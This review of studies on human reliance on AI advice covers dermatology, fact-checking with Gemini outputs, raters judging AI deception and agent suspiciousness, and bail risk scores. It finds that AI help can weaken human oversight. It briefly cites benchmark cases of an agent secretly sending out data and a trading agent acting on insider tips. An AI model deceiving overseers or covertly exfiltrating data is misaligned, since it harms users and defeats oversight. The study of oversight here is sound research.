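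In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, compared with 34% and 20% for people who received advice. These rates give a d′ of 0.48 for the second person and 0.43 for advice (calculated here from pooled rates, which can hide differences between datasets). The procedure therefore seems to gain mainly by accepting more of the AI's answers, so it would be a poor choice where the AI's errors are especially harmful.

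### Whether a first answer changes the final one

Measures based on switching assume that asking for a first answer doesn't affect what people do next. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that people may stay close to their first answer because they have committed to it, and that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI's output appears. Their own analysis therefore covers only people who see the AI's output from the start.

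Küper and colleagues had no such comparison group, so asking the dermatologists to answer before they saw the AI's advice may have caused some of their reluctance to switch. Xu and colleagues' results on the order of advice suggest that experiments that ask for a first answer may also underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the AI's output is already on the screen.

However, answering first doesn't always make people reluctant to change their answers. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 online workers in ChatBench, a 2025 experiment. The workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the dermatologists.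 But the workers were not specialists, and they could read the AI's response, whereas the dermatologists saw only a number, so commitment to a first answer may still matter more among experts.

If participants don't give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can't tell which individuals changed their minds. They can still use a separate unaided group to find out how accurate people would have been on the same cases. The choice depends partly on whether researchers want to estimate the effect of a system in use or understand how people respond to its advice.

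### Judging reliance by its outcome

All the measures that take correctness into account score a decision by its outcome, which can penalise sensible behaviour. When a dermatologist's first answer conflicted with the AI's advice, the AI was right 70.9% of the time (1,384 of 1,953). A dermatologist with no other way to tell who was right should have switched to the AI's answer every time. That policy would score 100% on relative AI reliance but 0% on relative self-reliance, which would look like a complete failure to resist wrong advice. The actual score of 85.6% on relative self-reliance could come from good judgement or from rarely following the AI.

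*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed the law-test data, instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker will sometimes follow wrong advice, and the framework doesn't count this as a fault. It measures two losses, one from following the AI at the wrong rate and the other from following it on the wrong cases. These match the distinction between the amount and quality of reliance.

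To explain these two losses, Kong and colleagues model a person who weighs their own evidence against the AI's. Suppose the person's evidence favours one answer by two to one and the AI's separate evidence favours the other by four to one. Ideally, the person combines the odds, which then favour the AI's answer by two to one. A person who trusts the AI too little gives its evidence less weight. Kong and colleagues estimate that the ChatBench workers gave it only 28.5% of the ideal weight. At that level, the AI's four to one counts as about 1.5 to one (own calculation), so the person keeps their own answer.

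The second source of loss is shared evidence. If the AI relies on the same clues as the person, its agreement adds little, but a person who overlooks this will count the clues twice. In the model, a weak AI can make such a person less accurate than they are alone. This can happen to somebody who gives the AI's evidence full weight and ignores the overlap entirely once they hold more than half of the AI's clues. A person who gives it only 28.5% of the ideal weight does not face this risk until the overlap reaches about 86% (own calculation from the model's formula), so distrust can sometimes protect people. Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. Too little trust was therefore the larger problem in their data, even though AI help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%.

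To estimate how better judgment about when to trust the AI would affect accuracy, Kong and colleagues used a statistical rule to choose the answer whenever a worker and the AI disagreed. The rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and how often the AI got that question right. With GPT-4o, the rule adopted the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama-3.1-8b, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers did better than the rule because they could judge the reasoning in the AI's response.

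That result shows the main difficulty with judging people by the information they had. Researchers have to decide what counts as information, and if they leave something out, people can appear to rely on AI badly when they are using knowledge that the benchmark lacks. Judging by outcome avoids this problem, and a missed cancer harms the patient even if the doctor's decision was reasonable. The outcome has to come first when researchers evaluate a system's effects. A benchmark based on the available information is more useful for deciding whether training or a better interface could improve people's choices, because no training can teach people to recognise errors that nothing in front of them reveals.

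### Whether one score can be enough

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that some researchers report how well people follow right advice and resist wrong advice separately or as a two-dimensional measure, while others combine the two into a sum or a ratio. A single score would make systems easier to rank, but the examples above show that it can hide opposite effects.

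Adding Schemmer and colleagues' two measures gives 1.00 for somebody who always ignores the AI and 1.00 for somebody who always follows it. The dermatologists score 0.96, slightly worse than either. People in the invented example score 0.73 with the AI and 1.00 if they ignore it, although their accuracy is the same either way (own calculations). The sum reflects how differently people treat right and wrong advice, but not how much they follow the AI or how often it contradicts them. A ratio of the two measures gives the same result for somebody who scores 80% on both as for somebody who scores 20% on both. Average accuracy also combines the two measures, weighting each by how often that kind of disagreement occurs, so it can stay the same while both change.

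Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Five of the 13 gave no underreliance rate, so readers could not tell whether a fall in overreliance came from better judgement or from following the AI less. Ten studies reported relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight agreement and eight the switching rate. The review probably overstates how well researchers measure reliance, because it excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the 22 studies had at least one experiment that asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Twenty used participants without relevant expertise, so the experiment with dermatologists is unusual.

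Most of these measures also require a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this makes the measures a poor fit for language models, because a user may accept one part of a response, reject another and change the question partway through. For such conversations, they suggest measuring how much of the AI's text users keep in their final version, how its influence changes from turn to turn, and whether users check its sources. They would also judge reliance by whether users achieved what they wanted, which for personal advice might become clear only days or weeks later.

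## Raters checking facts with nine forms of AI help

A language model's answer often includes sources, reasoning and a conclusion, and each can influence a reader differently. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which of these help people check facts. They asked people to rate whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Some raters had no AI help, and others saw one of nine selections from an AI fact-checker's output.

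Only one of the nine forms of help significantly changed average accuracy, but some of the other eight still changed raters' behaviour. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right and much worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results, or its arguments for both sides, performed much like unaided raters whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong.

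### Sentences the AI was unsure about

AI developers use human ratings to train and evaluate language models. As the models' answers become harder to check, raters may reward answers that only look good, so Jain and colleagues tested whether AI help could make the ratings more accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

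The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, further trained on fact-checks written by people. It broke each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and used the verdict that most of the valid runs reached. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, which could range from 50% to 100%.

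Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters in the first round 75.1%. But people did better when the AI's confidence was low, so Jain and colleagues proposed letting the AI decide whenever its confidence was above 62% and giving people the other 280 sentences. They compared the nine forms of help on these 280, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided raters 67.3%.

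This AI was less accurate than the raters it was helping, unlike the AI in the Wuhan experiment. If raters adopted its verdict on a random tenth of the sentences, their average accuracy would fall by about 0.7 points (own calculation, using the formula for blind following). Help that only made raters follow the AI more often could therefore not have raised the average.

### What the raters saw

Jain and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and used different people for each form of help:

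- the AI's search queries and results, with short extracts from the web pages;
- the same search results, plus the quotes that the AI had selected as evidence;
- the verdict alone;
- the verdict and the AI's confidence;
- the search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict;
- all of these, plus the AI's confidence;
- two other combinations that left out the verdict;
- a "debate", in which one full output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

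Each condition had an average of 72 raters, and each person rated about 36 sentences. All raters, including those without AI help, could search the web, so the experiment measured what the help added to a person's own research. Raters saw an on-screen warning that the AI's information could be misleading. The AI's verdict on each sentence was the same for every rater.

Jain and colleagues define overreliance more strictly than most researchers do. They count it only when a form of help made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters on cases the AI got wrong.

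### Which unaided figure is right

The article gives two figures for unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences. Its statistical appendix gives 67.3%, but the caption of its chart of average results gives 69.3%. Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of AI-correct cases and 61.5% of AI-incorrect ones, so the weighted average is:

0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4%

This fits the appendix, apart from rounding. An average of 69.3% would require the AI to be right on about 80% of the sentences (own calculations). The correction matters because the best form of help reached 73.3%, which is six points above 67.3% but only four above 69.3%.

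### Two kinds of null result

| Help | All 280 sentences | AI-correct | AI-incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Debate | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (own calculation) |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

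When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their average accuracy was 2.5 points higher than without help, a difference that chance could easily explain. Accuracy was about 15 points higher on AI-correct cases and about 16 points lower on AI-incorrect ones. The table's 45% accuracy on AI-incorrect cases comes from subtracting the contribution of AI-correct cases from the average. The reported regression suggests a similar figure, about 43% (own calculations), and gives strong evidence that this help reduced accuracy on those cases (*p* < 0.001). Raters who also saw the AI's confidence were right on 84% of AI-correct cases, and their accuracy on AI-incorrect cases also fell significantly.

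Debate and search results alone also left the average roughly unchanged, but without significant effects in either direction. They may still have had effects that the study didn't detect. For debate, the 95% confidence interval on AI-correct cases runs from a loss of about ten points to a gain of about four (own calculation), so the study could have missed a modest loss. But the interval excludes a gain anywhere near the 15 points that came with reasoning and a verdict. For search results, the article prints a coefficient of 0.25 on AI-correct cases, but its test statistic implies about 0.01 (own calculation). Neither would be statistically significant.

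Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate and the search results. Their timing data make this less likely for the search results, because raters who saw only search results took longer per sentence than any other group. These raters may have read the results carefully but learned little they could not have found themselves. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the team had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a better version might have more effect. The debate may also have helped some raters and misled others on the same sentences, which would not appear in this split.

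Unaided raters correctly judged about six in ten of the sentences that the AI got wrong, while those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict correctly judged fewer than half. An organisation that uses human raters to catch the AI's mistakes might miss this harm if it saw only the averages, and treat showing the reasoning and verdict as no more harmful than debate.

### Verdicts and confidence scores

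All six forms of help that included some mix of reasoning, verdict and confidence significantly raised accuracy on cases the AI got right. On cases the AI got wrong, the estimated effects of all six were negative, but only three were significant. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters overrely on a verdict when it comes with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when it appears alone.

The evidence for that distinction is thin. In cases where the AI was wrong, a verdict with a confidence score had an effect of −0.356 on the regression's scale (*p* = 0.042). The largest effect among the forms that did not reach significance was nearly the same, at −0.343. A safer conclusion is that reasoning with a verdict did the most harm and that the other four forms probably did some.

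The AI's confidence score never exceeded 62% on these 280 sentences, which should have warned raters. But adding the score to the reasoning and verdict changed the estimated harm only from −0.768 to −0.636. Raters who saw the score still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

Paying for accuracy did not eliminate overreliance either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions, offering raters who got at least 80% right a bonus equal to the hourly rate. Unaided raters offered the bonus were more accurate on cases the AI got wrong than those without it (67.1% against 61.4%), but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these cases than unaided raters. Better pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, perhaps because a path is easier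 to check than an argument about a fact.

### Evidence without the conclusion

Search results with quoted evidence were the exception, raising accuracy by 8.0 points on AI-correct cases (*p* = 0.009) and by 2.5 points on AI-incorrect ones, though the second change was too small to distinguish from no effect. Average accuracy rose by 6.0 points (*p* = 0.023). Discrimination, measured by d′ as for the dermatologists, was about 0.85 without help, 0.95 with reasoning and a verdict, and 1.18 with evidence (own calculations). Reasoning and a verdict therefore mainly made raters more willing to agree with the AI, while evidence seems to have helped them judge the sentences.

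The average gain is uncertain. If none of the nine forms had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ from the unaided group by this much would still be about 19% (own calculation, treating the nine tests as independent). Average accuracy with evidence was also not significantly higher than with reasoning and a verdict. The two forms differ more clearly when cases are split by whether the AI was correct. Accuracy with evidence was about seven points lower when the AI was correct and about 19 points higher when it was wrong.

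Jain and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict may rest on sound evidence. For example, the AI might quote the right web pages accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. Raters who saw only the evidence never saw that conclusion, so they may have seen nothing misleading in some AI-incorrect cases. Their 64.0% is therefore weak evidence that they could resist bad advice. It suggests that what the AI found was, on balance, harmless even when its verdict was wrong. To measure resistance, researchers would have to check each search result, quote and step of reasoning, and group the cases by whether the parts that raters saw were sound.

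Some other forms of help did better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, as one would expect when its verdicts are usually right. Jain and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test help on the cases people will actually receive.

### ChatGPT explanations in 2023

An earlier experiment had found nearly equal average accuracy with explanations and with sources, but the averages hid very different results. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool others. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, read ten Wikipedia passages per claim and explained whether the claim was true. Its answer was right for 78% of the claims. The table groups the claims by whether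 the single explanation was right, including for people who did not see it.

| What people saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% (own calculation) | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% (own calculation) | 87% | 43% |

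People who read explanations were as accurate on average as those who read the passages, and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A company that compared only average accuracy and speed would pick the explanations without noticing this problem.

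The gains over the claim-only group are not comparable with those in the DeepMind experiment. Si and colleagues gave the claim-only group no evidence, so the 14-point gain from passages measures the value of having any information. Jain and colleagues compared evidence with what people could find on their own, which is a much harder test.

Both experiments suggest that an AI's conclusion still influences people when they also see sources. In the 2023 experiment, people who saw the passages with the explanation spent as long on each claim as those who saw only the passages, so they probably read the passages. They still did worse when the explanation was wrong (43% against 54%), but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 16 people per group and about four wrong explanations per person.

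Presenting both sides had similar limits. In the 2023 experiment, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. GPT-3.5 misled some people by inventing facts to support the false side. Others got an accidental clue when it failed to argue for its assigned side.

The average result was more favourable with a newer model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 follow-up to the DeepMind study, tested showing people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. This help raised accuracy mainly on cases where the AI was correct. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%.

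### When the raters had practised

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, many of whom had since practised this task or similar ones. An average of 471 people took part in each condition. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided accuracy was now 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Search results with quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest help, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004).

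Better unaided performance could explain the change even if raters responded to the AI just as before. The AI was still right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the gap between its accuracy and the raters' unaided accuracy had doubled from 6.8 to 13.6 points. By the blind-following formula, the same amount of indiscriminate following would lower accuracy twice as much, and following the AI on a random 30% of sentences would be enough to produce the four-point loss (own calculations). Raters may also have learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's evidence would add less. Jain and colleagues report only averages for this round, so it is unclear whether evidence had stopped helping when the AI was right or had started to do harm when it was wrong.

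Practice may not fully explain the improvement, because the researchers did not assign which raters would practise. People who kept coming back may have been more capable or more interested in the task. Raters could also take part in several conditions, and some may have seen the same sentences before.

The later results also weaken the case for evidence as a lasting improvement. In a repeat of the evidence condition, open to people from the earlier experiments, raters got 75.1% of the 280 sentences right, only one point more than practised raters later achieved without help. Jain and colleagues also report that combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from evidence-aided raters gave 91.3% accuracy over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% using unaided raters. But the unaided votes came from the first round, before the raters had practised. In the last round, accuracy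 was 90.5% with evidence-aided raters and 90.3% with unaided raters.

The AI in these experiments is also dated. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to newer models and to judgements about AI safety. Small changes in average accuracy again hid a fall in how often people corrected the AI's errors.

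## Raters judging AI behaviour for safety

Human ratings used to train and test AI also cover whether a system lied or planned something dangerous, so a mistake that raters miss can persist in later systems. A second AI can do some of the checking, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* warns that it may share blind spots with the system it monitors. Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, similarly calls human oversight "an uncorrelated layer of defense" in its launch announcement, *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*.

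That case depends on people making different mistakes from the AI. In a study published in October 2026, Shi and colleagues compared people who judged AI behaviour and other safety-related questions with and without AI help.

### Eight datasets and two forms of help

The study used 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three directly concern AI behaviour: whether an assistant's message is deceptive (Liar's Bench), whether an AI agent acted suspiciously (SHADE-Arena), and whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it (SafeAgentBench). The others cover facts, reasoning, cultural knowledge, fairness and which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. The AI was therefore probably wrong more often than in ordinary use.

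The 416 raters, all recruited through Prolific, gave 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item without help, three others with one form of help, and three more with the other. The researchers treated the most common answer in each group of three as a committee's answer.

- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, gave up to three possible answers, each with a short argument. Raters saw them in random order and did not see which one Sonnet thought most likely.
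- **Subtasks.** Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

The second method was meant to give raters the subtasks the AI found hard. But on the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of all subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

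Before calculating the results below, Shi and colleagues corrected two errors in early versions of the data that had made committee results misleading. On one set of factual questions, the unaided committees included ratings from before the study, so they had about seven people while the aided ones had three. Larger committees vote more accurately, and the difference in size alone reversed the apparent effect of help. On the cultural questions, the software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of their format but only 0.08% of answers given with subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions.

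### Small net changes

| Committee accuracy | All items | AI-correct | AI-incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided, split by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | 76.3% | 36.7% |
| With candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 83.6% | 20.6% |
| Unaided, split by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | 77.7% | 36.2% |
| With subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89.2% | 21.8% |

(The AI-correct percentages are our own calculation. Shi and colleagues report the changes, which are +7.3 points with candidate answers and +11.5 with subtasks.)

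The unaided committees appear twice because Sonnet and Gemini got different items wrong. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, and Gemini's accuracy works out at 63.4%. Weighting the changes by these accuracies and the matching error rates recovers the net effects (own calculations):

candidate answers: 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

subtasks: 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = 7.3 − 5.3 = +2.0 points

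The pattern also holds for individual raters when each dataset counts equally. With candidate answers, their accuracy was 10.7 points higher on items the AI got right and 12.6 points lower on those it got wrong. With subtasks, it was 17.5 points higher and 10.8 points lower, respectively. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

Raters still tended to choose Sonnet's top-ranked answer when its ranking was hidden. When that answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% of the time on the chatbot replies. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. The arguments may have revealed Sonnet's ranking, but people might also tend to get these items wrong without AI help.

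In one example from Liar's Bench, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then reported to its manager. The report mentioned the tips, so the correct answer was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters chose it. Sonnet's argument for "deceptive" was that the agent "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade", while its argument for the other answer mentioned only partial disclosure. All three raters who saw these arguments chose "deceptive", but they were less confident on average than the unaided raters.

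### The errors that people can still correct

Average accuracy treats a rater's answer as if it replaced the AI's. An organisation that uses people to check an AI already has the AI's answer, so a person who is right where the AI is also right adds nothing to it. What people can add depends on the human-right, model-wrong share, which is the percentage of all items that people get right and the AI gets wrong:

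**human-right, model-wrong share = AI's error rate × people's accuracy on AI-incorrect items**

For unaided committees and Sonnet, correctable errors make up 12.7% of all items (0.347 × 36.7%). With candidate answers, the share falls to about 7.1% (0.347 × 20.6%). In a set of 3,957 items, that is a drop from about 500 correctable errors to about 280. For Gemini, the share falls from 13.2% to about 8.0% with subtasks. The aided shares are this report's own calculations.

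Adding this share to the AI's accuracy gives the highest accuracy that any method of choosing between the two answers could achieve. This maximum is 76.6% for Gemini with unaided people and about 71.4% (own calculation) for Gemini with committees given subtasks. The maximum was about five points lower with subtasks, even though the committees given them were two points more accurate on their own.

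People with AI help also lost most of their advantage over a second AI, because their right and wrong answers coincided more with the first AI's. Shi and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 0 when two judges' right and wrong answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It was 0.41 between unaided people and the models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The published rates imply about 0.62 between Sonnet and people who saw its candidate answers, and about 0.68 between Gemini and people who worked through its subtasks (own calculations). By this measure, aided people were no more independent of the AI than another AI was. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, also identifies the correlation between human and AI errors as a key factor in how much people can gain from AI predictions.

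Current methods fall far short of these maximum accuracies, leaving most of the 12.7% unrealised, because nobody knows in advance which answer is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairs of judges, with several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone.

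Still, the loss of independent judgement remained when the researchers combined the raters' answers with the AI's. In one analysis, they used the AI's answer unless the rater was more confident. This rule already used the AI's answer on 60–70% of all items, so the benefit of help largely disappeared on items the AI got right. On items the AI got wrong, the combined answers were 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen candidate answers than when they had worked unaided. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which chance could explain.

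Many rules about AI rely on people to catch its mistakes, so the two-point gain in average accuracy from subtasks does not by itself show that they are worthwhile. Jain and colleagues argue that human oversight of the kind required by the European Union's AI Act depends on complementary performance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that guidelines contain instructions to check AI output but don't give users effective ways to do so. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that some AI help could make the checking worse.

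### Averages over tasks and raters

The net effects also combine very different results across tasks. Both forms of help raised committee accuracy by over 30 points on Diff-Aware, a set of fairness questions based on legislation and medical sources. Candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of factual questions that require searching, and by 6.2 points on Liar's Bench. The table covers the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, so its figures differ slightly from those for all items.

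| Dataset | Test items | Unaided | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| SafeAgentBench | 511 | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Chatbot replies | 412 | 46% | 50% | 45% |
| Liar's Bench | 371 | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| FACTS | 240 | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| Reasoning | 238 | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | about 60% | 66% | 72% |
| Diff-Aware | 58 | 38% | 69% | 72% |

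On average, candidate answers lowered committee accuracy by 1.3 points if every item counts equally, but raised it by about 1.1 points (own calculation) if every dataset does. The cultural questions make up 39% of the test items and Diff-Aware less than 2%, so the per-item average mostly reflects a task on which candidate answers made little difference. Neither weighting is likely to match the mix of tasks at any particular organisation.

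Voting also reversed the effect of candidate answers. They raised individual raters' accuracy on the test items from about 58.9% to 60.8%, but lowered the accuracy of three-person committees formed from the same raters from 64.6% to 63.3%. Reporting only one of these measures would have hidden the reversal. Voting added 5.7 points to accuracy without candidate answers but only 2.5 points with them (own calculations). A vote can correct one person's mistake if the other two avoid it, but when all three see the same persuasive wrong answer, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

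On SafeAgentBench, the average also combined better decisions about safe plans with worse decisions about unsafe ones. Committees correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans described in detail when unaided, 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with candidate answers, while accuracy on safe plans rose. They therefore approved 10.3% of these unsafe plans without help and 18.8% with candidate answers (own calculation). Average accuracy counts needlessly refusing a safe task and carrying out a dangerous one as equal errors.

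Sonnet's judgements may explain the direction of this change. In one group of robot tasks, unaided people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people accepted only one that Sonnet refused. Because Sonnet accepted more of these tasks than people did, raters who followed its suggestions would approve more plans, both safe and unsafe. An evaluation should report unsafe plans approved and safe plans refused separately, as with missed cancers and false alarms in breast screening.

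### What the comparison cannot show

*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) presents the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% as the effect of AI help. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. They ran the unaided and aided conditions as separate studies on Prolific between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how often raters searched the web or used another AI, which they did not measure.

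A difference in ability alone is unlikely to explain the result, because less able raters should do worse whether the AI is correct or incorrect. Aided raters did better when the AI was correct and worse when it was incorrect, as expected if they followed the AI. The earlier experiments on explanations also found similar results. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than the exact size of the effects.

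The evidence from single datasets is weaker because some of it comes from very few people. Only 11 raters judged the robot tasks without help, making about 175 judgements each (own calculation), and only 13 judged the fairness questions. The higher approval of unsafe plans could partly reflect unusual caution among those 11 raters. The confidence intervals for committee accuracy don't cover this possibility, because they allow for a different sample of items but not for different raters.

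Another problem is that Shi and colleagues grouped items by the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On FACTS, for example, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it suggested candidate answers to raters. Committee accuracy on the FACTS test items fell by 27.1 points with candidate answers, but Sonnet alone was wrong on only 18.8% of them. So at least eight points of the loss (own calculation) must come from items that count as AI-correct, probably because the advice on many of them was wrong.

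The same mismatch can occur with subtasks. One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini's own final answer was correct, so the item counts as AI-correct. But raters saw only its subtasks, each rater's set started from a different fact, and all three reached different wrong answers. Such cases make the gain on AI-correct items a poor estimate of the effect of correct advice. Sorting items by the advice shown might show a larger difference between the effects of right and wrong advice, but Shi and colleagues do not report that analysis.

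Errors in the reference answers could instead make the harm look larger than it was. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, raters seemed to rely too much on the AI's verdict that an agent was suspicious. When Shi and colleagues read the transcript, they found that the agent had secretly sent out data, as the AI had described. The dataset's label seems to record whether the agent's hidden task succeeded rather than whether the agent acted suspiciously. Another label says that a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance, which Shi and colleagues describe as debatable.

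When a label is wrong, an AI that gives the true answer counts as wrong, and a rater who follows it appears to have overrelied on it. Shi and colleagues required labels to be at least 90% accurate. If 10% of the labels were wrong and Sonnet gave the true answer on all of those items, they would make up 29% of its supposed errors (own calculation). That is an extreme case, but a smaller share could still account for part of the measured loss.

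The study also cannot show which form of help is better. Because of budget limits, only Sonnet supplied candidate answers and only Gemini supplied subtasks, so the method, the model or both may explain why committees with subtasks were more accurate.

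## Judges given pretrial risk scores

The people who rated AI behaviour worked on items with reference answers, even if some of those answers were wrong. When a judge decides whether to release somebody before trial, there may never be a reference answer, because if the judge keeps the person in jail, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges who saw the score demanded money for release about as often as judges who did not. This average hides two opposite shifts, because judges who saw the score became stricter in cases where its recommendation was strict and slightly more lenient in the others.

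### Even and odd case numbers

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner (called a judge in the research papers) holds a first hearing. The judge can grant a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. This choice does not fully determine who goes free. Some people pay their bail, and others stay in jail at another authority's request despite having a signature bond.

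The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points formula that uses a person's age and criminal history, but not their race or sex. It rates two risks from 1 to 6, that the person will miss a court date and that they will commit a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout of it only if the case number was even. Staff numbered the cases in order of arrival, so this was close to random assignment. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The experiment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and Imai and colleagues analysed the first hearings of 1,891 people from its first year.

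Judges granted signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the score (74.8%) and 705 of 948 with it (74.4%). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports counts that let us split the same cases by recommendation. We calculated the percentages ourselves.

| Score's recommendation | Cash bail, score not shown | Cash bail, score shown | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
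| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.8 to 15.8 points for the first change and −7.2 to 0.4 points for the second (own calculations). Overall, judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 points more often when they saw it (standard error 2.0). Staff calculated the score from existing records, so nothing the judge did at the hearing could change which row a case was in.

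### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table shows that judges followed the score, but not whether they were right to. On the simplest view, a recommendation of cash bail is right if the person would have committed a crime or missed a court date if released on a signature bond. Researchers can check this only when the judge granted a signature bond.

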